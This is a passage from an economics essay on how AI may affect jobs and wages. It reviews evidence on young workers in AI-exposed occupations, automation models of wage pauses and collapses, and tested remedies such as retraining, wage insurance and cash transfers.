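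Exposed occupations had also boomed before ChatGPT, during the pandemic, when office work could continue from home. Young workers' employment in them rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022. A return to normal should have ended there, but the decline continued for more than three years, by a further 17 points.

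The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample has too many people in exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, which covers the whole country, shows a gap of 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. However, government employment records show a similar pattern to the ADP data by age and industry. Young Americans' employment in exposed occupations has probably fallen in relative terms, but by less than 19% nationally.

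### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

If AI is replacing junior staff, firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven highly exposed occupations including software development, accountancy and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's earnings and hours, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

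Two years after the release, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used them every day, and the results rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

The Danish results are the best evidence against the claim that AI had begun to replace young workers by 2024. The data end in December 2024, but the gap in the American payroll data was already large by then, so the end date alone is not a reason to dismiss them. However, the Danish method compares some firms with others, so it would miss anything that affected them all. A company that expects AI to do junior work in two years' time may stop recruiting juniors now, whether or not it has bought a chatbot. A firm without AI may also lose business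 to one that has it, and then hire fewer people. The results also cover only the AI systems that firms were using in 2024, and AI systems have since become much more capable.

Young people who cannot get a job exposed to AI may find a different one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the labour market. Recent graduates' unemployment was no higher than in earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

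This is consistent with the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now manages a shop counts as employed. The American teenagers who took lower-paid restaurant work after dial telephones eliminated switchboard jobs would also count as employed. Unemployment figures don't measure that kind of loss, which would appear in earnings, probably after some years.

Germany shows a similar split. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), based on 140 occupations, reports that employment of new entrants is falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment remains stable. According to medianet's *Ifo* (2026), ifo also asked firms that already use AI how it would affect wages over the next five years. For workers without a degree, about half of the firms expected lower pay for those with less than five years' experience,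 and about 40% expected it for those with more. For experienced graduates, 26% of firms expected AI to raise pay. Managers' five-year forecasts are weak evidence, but they suggest that the effect may extend beyond hiring to pay.

### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group on jobs and skills, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report's finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll study, the shortfall comes from workers not being hired. In the year to June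 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the wider economy.

The 1.5 million depends on the trend the researchers chose. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier arrived at twice that number in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the faster growth of 2015 to 2019, 1.9% a year. Over seven years, 30 million jobs would grow to 34.2 million at that rate, but only 32.6 million at 1.2%. Neither trend can show how many office jobs there would have been without AI. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes of the shortfall.

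Timing is a further reason for doubt. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Hardly any employer could have been using it by then, so something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

Output in these industries has continued to grow with fewer workers. These industries produce more than 40% of US output with about 20% of US workers, and Levanon credits them with most of a recent surge in national productivity. If output per worker in industries of that size rises by 5% and their employment does not change, national output rises by about 2%. Base pay has grown more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs, which suggests that they may be getting less than their share of such gains, but the difference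 is small and base pay excludes bonuses and company stock.

### Is this the Industrial Revolution again?

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argued in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that some technologies replace workers and others make them more productive. Early factory machines mostly replaced skilled craftsmen, and wages lagged until later machines increased the demand for skilled people. Frey thought the age of computers resembled those early decades. Acemoglu and Johnson draw a similar lesson for AI, arguing that wages depend on whether technology creates new tasks for people and on workers' bargaining power.

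The Economist, in May 2026, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, in December 2025, argued that comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution is misleading. The British evidence gives several reasons to agree. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income did not fall for long, the most quoted precedent for AI may not have happened as Allen first described it. British workers' living standards did stagnate, but much of this was due to rapid population growth and expensive food, which mostly do not apply now. Workers today can also vote and join unions.

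The point about population is the strongest of these, but AI could undermine it. A program that can do a whole job, and that a company can copy at little cost, adds to the supply of labour much as population growth did in Britain. Slow population growth should protect wages today if AI remains a tool that people use, but less so if AI replaces people across many jobs. Modern workers' votes and unions help only if governments act faster than Parliament did.

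National averages are weak evidence for either side of this argument. Britain's hand spinners and handloom weavers would have been ruined whether or not labour's share of national income fell. For a young person who wants to be a programmer, the history of those trades is a closer comparison than the national wage.

### Speed, reach and new work

Steam power made its largest contribution to British growth almost a century after Watt patented his engine. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that nearly half of American workers were using generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. On one test of software engineering, the success rate of AI systems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. In Denmark, about 40% of workers in exposed occupations had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to encourage it.

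But AI use has spread much faster than displacement. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. So far the most exposed occupations have not shrunk. If exposed occupations began to shrink by 5% a year, retirements of about 2.5% a year, the rate used above for the bootmakers, could account for at most half of the decline, and only if employers hired no beginners.

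AI also affects more of the economy than the early machines did. Textiles, metals and machine-making employed 13% of British workers in 1851, and telephone operators were about 4% of young, white, American-born working women in 1920. In the ADP data, the two occupation groups most exposed to AI accounted for 57% of the jobs held by people aged 22 to 25, although the sample overstates that share. This breadth matters because displaced workers need other jobs. The women whom telephone companies no longer hired could become typists because automating the switchboard did not automate typing. A language model can do part of the work of a bookkeeper, a customer service agent and a programmer, so moving between these occupations offers less protection.

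Other work is still plentiful. Less exposed occupations have taken on more young people, and the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a September 2026 Wall Street Journal article headlined "Americans Without College Degrees Are Having One of the Best Job Markets in Years". However, graduates with debts may find a job that needs no degree a poor substitute. Switching to such jobs would also become harder if robots became as good at manual work as language models are at office work.

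Past machines, such as those that stitched boots, eventually created jobs because somebody had to run them. AI is creating new tasks too. Humlum and Vestergaard found that where employers did nothing to encourage AI use, 8% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 17% where employers did encourage it. The new tasks included drafting material with a chatbot, checking its output and writing rules for its use. People who had used chatbots were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few switched to affect the average.

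Some of the tasks that AI has created, such as checking a draft or writing a policy, are the kind of work that language models do, so a better model may take them over. This is the most important difference between AI and nineteenth-century machines, since a sewing machine could not supervise other sewing machines, and it makes past recoveries a less reliable guide to what will follow AI. The Danish survey cannot show how long the new tasks will last. Some may remain with people because somebody has to take responsibility for the result, or because customers prefer a person.

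### Signs of a repeat

The Economist named three signs that together would warn of a new Engels' pause: income per head growing by more than 2.5% a year, weak wages and a jump in profits. Each can occur for harmless reasons. Fast growth with rising wages is an ordinary boom, and wages are often weak in a recession. All three together would mean that the economy was producing much more but workers were getting little of the gain.

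The effect would build up quickly. If output per worker grew by 2.5% a year and real pay by 0.5%, a labour share of income that started at 60% would fall to about 49% after ten years (0.6 × (1.005/1.025)¹⁰). Allen's original figures for Britain show a fall of similar size, but over about half a century.

The gap between pay and output per worker is a better guide than the speed of growth. British output per worker grew by only 0.63% a year at the height of Engels' pause, from 1800 to 1830, so Britain would not have met the growth threshold. A modern economy with several years of 1.5% growth and flat wages would not meet it either, even though its workers would be in the position of the British generation of 1800.

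National figures may also show the effects late, because people who never get a first job in their chosen field barely change average pay. The ages of the people affected could give an earlier signal. AI resembles the sewing machine in bootmaking as long as firms only hire fewer beginners, but it will look more like the power loom if experienced workers in exposed occupations also begin to lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of such job losses in their data up to June 2026, but they cite research from California with suggestive evidence that layoffs are already more common among graduates in exposed work.

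## How long an AI wage squeeze could last: the models

A temporary fall in wages can look like a permanent one for years. In a pause, real wages stagnate or fall but eventually pass their old level, although people who retire before then still lose. In a lasting fall, people's work stays worth less than before. Models of automation can produce either result, sometimes after a small change in one assumption. They can't forecast what AI will do, because nobody has measured the most important inputs well, but they show what a recovery would depend on.

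### Waiting for investment

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) divide capital into two kinds. Robots, which here include AI software, replace workers. Traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, makes workers more productive. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, so the owners of capital do all the investing, as in Allen's model of Britain.

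When robots improve, producing things becomes cheaper, and somebody has to receive the saving. With the paper's starting shares of income, and if both kinds of capital earn the same return, small percentage changes follow this rule:

0.61 × change in wages = 0.04 × improvement in robots − 0.39 × change in the return on capital

If robots become 10% more productive and the return on capital does not change, wages rise by about 0.7%. If the return rises by 5%, wages fall by about 2.5%. Better robots at first make capital much more profitable, so wages fall. The high return then encourages owners to invest more, and the squeeze lasts until that investment brings the return back to normal and wages rise.

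A wage squeeze can last a long time, partly because investment goes to robots first. In one simulation, robot productivity triples, with most of the increase in the first fifteen years. The stock of traditional capital shrinks at first and does not pass its starting level until year 14, and wages do not pass theirs until year 20. In the end, wages are 24% higher and output is 71% higher, but labour's share of income has fallen permanently from 61% to 44%.

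In a second version, robots can do only some tasks. The results depend most on the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. At an elasticity of 2.5, wages fall by up to 5% and take 27 years to recover. At 5, they fall by up to 21% and take 38 years. If investment responds much more strongly to profits, recovery in the second case takes only 24 years, but wages fall by up to 36% because owners also buy robots faster. Under the other assumptions tried at these two elasticities, if wages fall at all, they stay low for 12 to 51 years. At higher elasticities, even modest improvements in robots can hold wages down for far longer: 142 years in a simulation with an elasticity of 10, and more than two centuries in one with an elasticity of 20.

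Two changes to the model make the wage loss permanent. If robots are perfect substitutes for people in every task, wages end up 13% lower while output grows without limit. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, the average wage still recovers, but low-skilled wages end up 26% to 56% lower.

Economists could estimate the elasticity by tracking how much spending firms shift from wages to AI as AI gets cheaper. Berg and colleagues found no direct estimates, so they made a rough one of about 2.1 from American data on computers and communications equipment. AI may well replace people more easily than that equipment did. The recovery also requires owners to keep investing until the return on capital falls fully back to normal. By the rule above, a return that settled at 11.1% instead of 11% would cancel almost all of the wage gain from a 10% improvement in robots.

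### Waiting for a new generation

Workers' skills may take longer to change than the stock of machines. Suppose a technology requires 30% of workers to be in occupations that now employ 10%, and 2.5% of the workforce retires and is replaced each year. If half of the new entrants choose the growing occupations and nobody else moves, the share in those occupations rises by (50% − 10%) × 2.5%, or one percentage point a year, so the change takes twenty years. If existing workers moving into those occupations added another percentage point a year, it would take ten.

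Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, found an American example of each kind. After 1900, when electricity and assembly lines raised productivity in manufacturing, men moved quickly into the occupations that factories used most. Over forty years, the response of men under 30 was only 21% larger than that of older men. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised relative pay in the occupations that benefited most, but relative employment in them did not grow until after 2000. Almost all of that growth came from younger men, whose response was 124% larger than that of older men.

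They propose that factory jobs required much the same tasks as other work in 1900, while the jobs that expanded with computers did not. If older workers lack the skills to move into the growing occupations, pay there rises further, which gives young people a stronger reason to train for them. Their model reproduces both episodes by changing one number, which measures how readily existing workers move when relative pay changes and is set to zero for the computer episode.

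The evidence for the earlier episode is thinner because the census did not collect income data before 1940 and the descriptions of what each occupation involved come from much later. Even so, the contrast between older and younger workers is large, and Adão and colleagues find that computer-intensive occupations grew more among the young in all 17 developed countries they checked.

A slow transition of this kind need not lower anyone's pay, but it delays the gains, so most go to later generations. It also depends on young people being able to enter the occupations that the technology favours. With AI, the young are so far losing ground in the most exposed occupations while older workers keep their jobs, so new entrants will have to find growing occupations elsewhere. The ages and previous jobs of the people who join those occupations would give an early indication of how long the transition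 will last. If many are over 30 and come from shrinking trades, adjustment could take years, but if nearly all are new to the workforce, it will probably take decades.

### Running out of human tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines steadily become able to do tasks higher in the ranking.

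Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that one task cannot easily make up for a lack of another, and that a worker and a unit of machinery are equally good at any automated task. If *s* is the share of tasks automated and *K* is the machinery per worker, then output per worker and the wage are

*Y* = 1 / (*s*²/*K* + (1 − *s*)²) and *w* = (1 − *s*)² × *Y*²

as long as *s* is below *K*/(*K* + 1). Beyond that point the wage is 1, the same as the return on a unit of machinery. For two amounts of machinery, the results are:

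| Tasks automated | Output (*K* = 4) | Wage (*K* = 4) | Wage (*K* = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.52 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest, which are still in short supply. Wages eventually fall as too many people compete for too few remaining tasks. More machinery postpones the fall, and at 80% automation it raises the wage from 1.00 to 3.24. But once machines can do every task, a worker earns only what a unit of machinery earns, however much is invested.

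Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh consider a case in which some tasks always remain and machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining ones each year. With the values they chose, automating 1% a year raises wages by 2% a year in the long run. Wage growth is fastest, at 18% a year, when the automation rate is 9%. Above that rate, investment can't keep up and wages grow more slowly. Wages stop growing when the automation rate reaches 18%, and collapse if it is higher.

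These illustrative thresholds rest on the assumption that, in a fully automated economy, a unit of capital produces half its own value in output every year. If it produced 30% instead, wage growth would peak at an automation rate of 4%, and wages would collapse above 8%.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The two AGI dates come from the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away:

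| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse early, begin to recover around year 9 |

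With the starting values used, wages fall by nearly two-thirds in a collapse. Only the bout of automation produces a pause, after which wages recover because investment catches up while there is still work only people do.

A government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth could slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone until year 14 and then limit it to 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

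The long-run results also depend on what else is scarce. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, earns 10% of national income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if AI automates research and speeds up invention enough, capital becomes more productive and wages rise with it, even though a worker is still worth no more in production than a machine.

The most important assumption is that AI will remain unable to do some tasks. Researchers could check it by testing successive AI systems on the same large sample of real work. If the share of tasks AI cannot do falls from 40% to 20% to 10%, each generation is halving what remains, and people will keep some tasks for a long time. If the share falls from 40% to 20% to zero, the AGI scenarios are the better guide.

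### When the loss is jobs

The models above assume that everyone who wants work finds it, so all of the harm shows up in pay. Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reissued in February 2026, allow for unemployment. In their model AI learns from the workers who use it, while errors gradually erode what it can do:

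growth of AI capability = *μH* − *δ*

In Wang and Wong's model, better AI makes workers more productive but also gives employers more opportunities to replace them. As employment falls, AI has fewer people to learn from. It stops improving when *H* = *δ*/*μ*, where *H* is the share of the workforce with a job, *δ* is the rate at which AI's abilities erode, and *μ* is the rate at which AI learns from workers. This puts *H* at 0.462/0.632, or 73%. Employment starts at 95%, so 23% of jobs disappear, half of them within five years. Wang and Wong describe the accompanying rise in productivity as threefold, but their detailed figure is an increase of 366%. People who keep their jobs earn more, but employment never recovers.

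The 73% depends on two numbers that are close to guesses. To get *μ*, Wang and Wong start with 0.001, a common setting for how far engineers adjust an AI model at each step of training. They treat this as what AI learns in an hour of work, though nothing connects the two, and then assume that 30% of workers use AI. The survey they cite puts that share between 20% and 40%. The same method gives long-run employment of 55% if the share is 40%, but at 20%, AI learns too slowly to make up for its errors and its capability shrinks from the start. Their value for *δ* comes from Moore's law, which describes how fast computer chips improve.

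Output in the model grows by about 7% every year and doubles in ten years. Wang and Wong say that this matches a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7% growth from AI, but that forecast is for the whole decade.

The predicted job losses are easier to check. In the model, unemployment rises from 5% to more than 16% in five years. In the United States, it was 4.0% in November 2026, four years after the release of ChatGPT. The five years might reasonably be counted from a later date, but so far there is no sign of such a rise.

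Wang and Wong also find a different possible outcome if employers have much more bargaining power or replacing workers costs more. Employers then keep their workers but pay them a lower share of output, AI goes on learning from them, and employment rises slightly. At some levels of bargaining power and replacement cost, both outcomes are possible, and Wang and Wong warn that no one could tell from current data which one the economy was heading for.

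### Who can work in the AI sector

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) models AI as something that people have to make. Some workers, such as machine learning engineers, are essential for building it. Others, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do work that AI can replace. A third group, including doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor does work it can replace.

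As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so does the pay of the workers it can replace. Some of these workers move to the AI sector, where they help train, check and install the technology. Replaceable workers' pay stops falling once all of them have moved, and from then on it is a fixed share of output and rises as the economy grows.

In the main example, replaceable workers and engineers contribute equally to making AI. The pay of replaceable workers falls while an index of AI productivity rises from 2 to 3.46. The equations imply that these workers lose 45% of their pay in this phase, while total output grows by 10%. Their pay then rises, but it does not return to its original level until the index reaches about 21.

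How long this takes depends on the speed of AI progress. If AI productivity grew by 20% a year, pay would fall for three years and take almost ten more to recover. At 5% a year, it would fall for 11 years and take another 37 to recover. Faster progress shortens the period of lower pay in this model, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model it can make wages collapse. The results differ because Jackson and Kanik assume that workers change jobs at once and that AI requires no investment in machinery.

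If only engineers can work in the AI sector, the transition never ends. Replaceable workers have no other work to move into, so their pay keeps falling towards zero while everyone else's rises.

Researchers could find out which case is closer to the truth by tracking what share of pay at AI companies and their contractors goes to people from exposed occupations, and whether that share lasts. In the model, AI does none of the work of making AI. If AI took over the training and checking as well, displaced workers could no longer move into those jobs, and the result would probably be closer to the endless transition.

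### Telling a pause from a lasting fall

Rising wages are only weak evidence against a coming collapse, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario wages rise until shortly before they collapse. The return on capital is more informative in principle. It jumps during a pause in wage growth and then falls as investment catches up, but under full automation it stays high no matter how much people invest, because new machines no longer need workers to operate them. Telling the two cases apart could take decades, however. In Allen's figures for Britain, the profit rate was still high long after wages had begun to rise.

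Pay in occupations that AI cannot yet do may be an earlier indicator. If it rises even as displaced workers move into these occupations, human work is still scarce and investment is keeping up. If pay stagnates or falls there too, people are crowding into a shrinking set of tasks.

The difference matters less to older workers, because even in the shortest low-wage phase that Berg and colleagues report, someone who was 55 at the start would be 67 before wages recovered.

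## Helping displaced workers: what has been tested

Governments have offered retraining, wage subsidies, cash and job-search help to workers who cannot wait for wages to recover, and economists have carefully tested several of these remedies. Much of the evidence comes from American workers who lost manufacturing jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They lost their jobs to foreign competition rather than machines, but they too had to retrain, move, accept worse pay or stop working.

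### Places that recovered without their old workers

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used payroll and census records to compare areas whose industries faced heavy Chinese competition with areas that faced less. They isolated the effect of China's growth by using its exports to eight other rich countries. The table gives the estimated effect on an area one standard deviation more exposed than another. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000:

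| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Exposed areas lost about one manufacturing job in seven. They had more than replaced these jobs by 2019, but almost all the recovery came after 2010. Their employment rates stayed lower because their populations also grew. If a town of 1,000 adults goes from 700 jobs to 721 while its adult population grows to 1,045, its employment rate falls from 70% to 69%. The estimated drop in the employment rate as of 2019 is within the margin of error, so the rate may have recovered more than the table suggests.

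Few of the new jobs went to people who had lost manufacturing jobs. Exposed manufacturing workers were 2.5 percentage points more likely than others to end up working outside manufacturing in the same area. Since only about a tenth of working-age adults had manufacturing jobs in 2000, these moves could fill less than a tenth of the new jobs. Most went to immigrants taking their first American job and to people who had been under 18 in 2000. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education. Autor and colleagues suggest that some of the demand for these services came from retired factory workers, whose pensions and health care the federal government pays for.

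The incumbents' own employment rate fell by about one percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, when a worker who was 40 in 2000 would have been 59. But many were in worse jobs. Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third lost the most, while those in the best-paid third had nearly caught up. Exposed workers also became less likely to take a job in another area, contrary to what most economists expected.

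Over the two decades, manufacturing shrank mainly because fewer young men without degrees entered it, much as happened in Victorian bootmaking. The trade shock therefore worsened the careers of existing manufacturing workers and deprived young men starting work of a relatively well-paid first job.

*To Find Relative Earnings Gains After the China Shock, Look Upstream* (Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo, 2026) finds that American workers outside manufacturing gained in relative earnings when their employers' suppliers faced Chinese competition. The gains were smaller for low earners and absent for manufacturing workers. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of a 2021 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, reports that 6.3% of the population lost real income after allowing for cheaper goods. The country could probably have afforded to compensate such a small group,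 but the help it offered fell well short of their losses.

The results also complicate the usual argument for subsidizing struggling regions. A subsidy that attracts employers to a former factory town may mostly benefit newcomers and school-leavers. It may still be worthwhile, but it is a poor way to compensate the workers the factory laid off.

### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program created in 1974, paid for displaced workers to retrain. Training cost about $10,000 a year for two years, and trainees received about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment pay. People who choose to retrain may be more determined than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. Some of the officials who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified were more lenient than others, so similar groups could get different decisions by luck. *Can Displaced Labor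 Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used these differences to avoid the problem.

Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during their courses, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages. The yearly advantage shrank, however, and had disappeared by the tenth year. It faded only in states where courses were short, and Hyman suspects that the skills taught there went out of date.

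Retraining also helped people leave declining areas and industries. In places with high unemployment, it made displaced workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The program's return, with lost earnings and public spending counted as costs, was between 0% and 9.1% a year, which Hyman considers a low estimate. An earlier official evaluation found little benefit, but its trainees had finished their courses during a deep recession.

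Training tied to a particular industry has produced larger gains. Programs of this kind screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want and help trainees find jobs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized evaluations with 6,465 participants:

| Evaluation | Main industries | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
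| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport | 14% | 12%, after six to seven years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | IT, health care, construction | 29% | No later data |
| Year Up | IT, finance | 39% | 34%, in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care | None, as most were still training | 15%, in year 11 |

The gains came mostly from better-paid jobs, not from more people working, and they depended on the provider. MDRC, the research organization that ran the WorkAdvance trial, found that by year seven only one of the trial's four sites, the New York IT program Per Scholas, had raised average earnings. Evidence-Based Programs' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* reports that the program raised earnings by about 15% over ten years and cost about $8,000 per person. The programs selected low-income people for motivation and basic skills, so a displaced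 50-year-old accountant might benefit much less.

Retraining can therefore shorten a loss, and the unemployment pay that comes with it reduces the loss in the meantime. But retraining works only if the new occupation lasts. Some of the best results come from IT courses whose participants enrolled years before ChatGPT, and AI can now do much of the work they taught. Per Scholas has adapted before, by moving from computer repair to broader IT skills, but AI may advance too quickly for training providers to adapt again.

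So far, workers in AI-exposed occupations have been able to retrain for other work. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took publicly funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. Most of this came from moving into less exposed occupations. The comparison was not randomized, and it covers a period when those occupations were hiring.

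*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million American workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are better placed than most to change jobs if they have to, while the other 10.8 million are not. The paper's index measures each worker's own resources and doesn't account for how many others would be looking for work at the same time. If millions of office workers trained as nurses or electricians, they would compete with one another and could push down pay in those occupations. Retraining would then help those who moved early more than those who followed.

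### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Workers aged 50 or over who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance could choose it instead of training. The insurance paid up to half the gap for up to two years. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $38,000 could receive up to $6,000 a year.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records on 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefit rules also change at 50, so the researchers removed that effect using workers whose applications had been refused. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect had disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers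 earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a large gain compared with the average of $68,630 among workers just too young to qualify.

Eligible workers gained mainly because they spent about four months less out of work. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy led to lower wages or worse employers, as critics had feared. Nor did it move people into growing industries, which supporters had hoped it would do. The younger workers in the comparison could still get training and extended unemployment pay, so the study measures the value of adding wage insurance to that package. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, a study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), suggests that the two remedies are about equally good in the longer run.

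The scheme appears to have saved the government money, because higher tax receipts and lower unemployment payments exceeded the subsidies. The rules for qualifying matter, however. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the wage gap but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. A German scheme required people to apply before starting the new job, and few took part.

Wage insurance shortens the time without work and makes up part of the pay cut for two years, but it does not restore the old wage. If AI advances unpredictably, it has an advantage over retraining because nobody has to guess which occupations will last. It still depends on there being jobs to take. The effects were similar in areas of high and low unemployment, which is encouraging, but the participants were a small part of the workforce. If many occupations shrank at once, subsidized workers might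 take jobs that others would have filled, and Hyman and colleagues warn that their cost estimate ignores such effects.

### Cash

Cash payments don't depend on finding a job or choosing a course. In a trial run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the comparison group. Since they received $11,400 a year more in payments, they were about $9,400 a year better off.

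Recipients spent more, mostly on everyday goods and services. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on how many completed a degree, though younger recipients may have studied more. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but not afterwards. The money therefore eased hardship but did little to help people into better work.

The trial was not designed to test help for displaced workers. At the start, 58% of participants had jobs, according to a summary by ACF, a US government agency. Someone who has just lost a well-paid job might use the money differently, for example to search longer for a suitable new one. The trial also cannot show what would happen if everyone in a town received payments, or if people expected them to be permanent.

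Cash is the remedy least affected by how much work AI takes over. If jobs were plentiful, the $2,000 fall in other income would be a cost of the policy. If there were too few jobs, it would do less harm if some people worked less, because others could take their places. But the payments would cost more as more people needed support, while taxes on wages would bring in less.

### Job-search help and unemployment pay

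Unemployment pay cushions the loss of a job for up to 26 weeks in most of the United States. Help with applications and interviews is meant to get people back to work sooner. Its effect depends heavily on how many jobs are available. If twenty people want the same ten jobs, coaching ten of them may only change who gets hired, but if employers have more vacancies than applicants, coaching can fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

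In a large French experiment with young jobseekers, researchers varied both who received help and how many people received it in each area, so they could measure the effect on jobseekers who got none. Katz and colleagues report that, where unemployment was high, recipients gained substantially at the expense of those who got no help. There was no such effect where unemployment was low.

Denmark combines generous unemployment pay with job-search help. Employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, but benefits can last for two years, and claimants have to look for work or train. In a slump caused by AI, the benefits would keep supporting people for as long as the state could pay them. The French results suggest that the job-search help would become less useful as more people needed it.

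### First jobs for the young

Most of these remedies are designed for people who have already had a job. A graduate who has never been hired usually has no claim to unemployment pay and no former wage to insure. This is a serious gap if AI mainly hurts the young.

The best evidence for helping entrants comes from Year Up, which serves disadvantaged Americans aged 18 to 24. They train for six months in IT or finance and then spend six months as interns, often at large firms. Evidence-Based Programs reports that in a randomized trial with 2,544 participants, those offered a place earned 30% more in the seventh year, a gain of $8,251. Traditional youth programs in the United States have usually raised earnings by less than 10%. Year Up costs about $28,290 per person, but employers pay 59% of that in return for the interns' work.

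Internships and apprenticeships might suit the present problem better than classroom courses. If AI mainly replaces textbook knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest, beginners need a way to gain the practical skill that employers still want. Firms that no longer need junior work have little reason to train them, and those that did would risk losing them to competitors. A subsidy could offset both problems. But Year Up's trainees were preparing for entry-level office jobs, so its results might not hold if AI took over those jobs.

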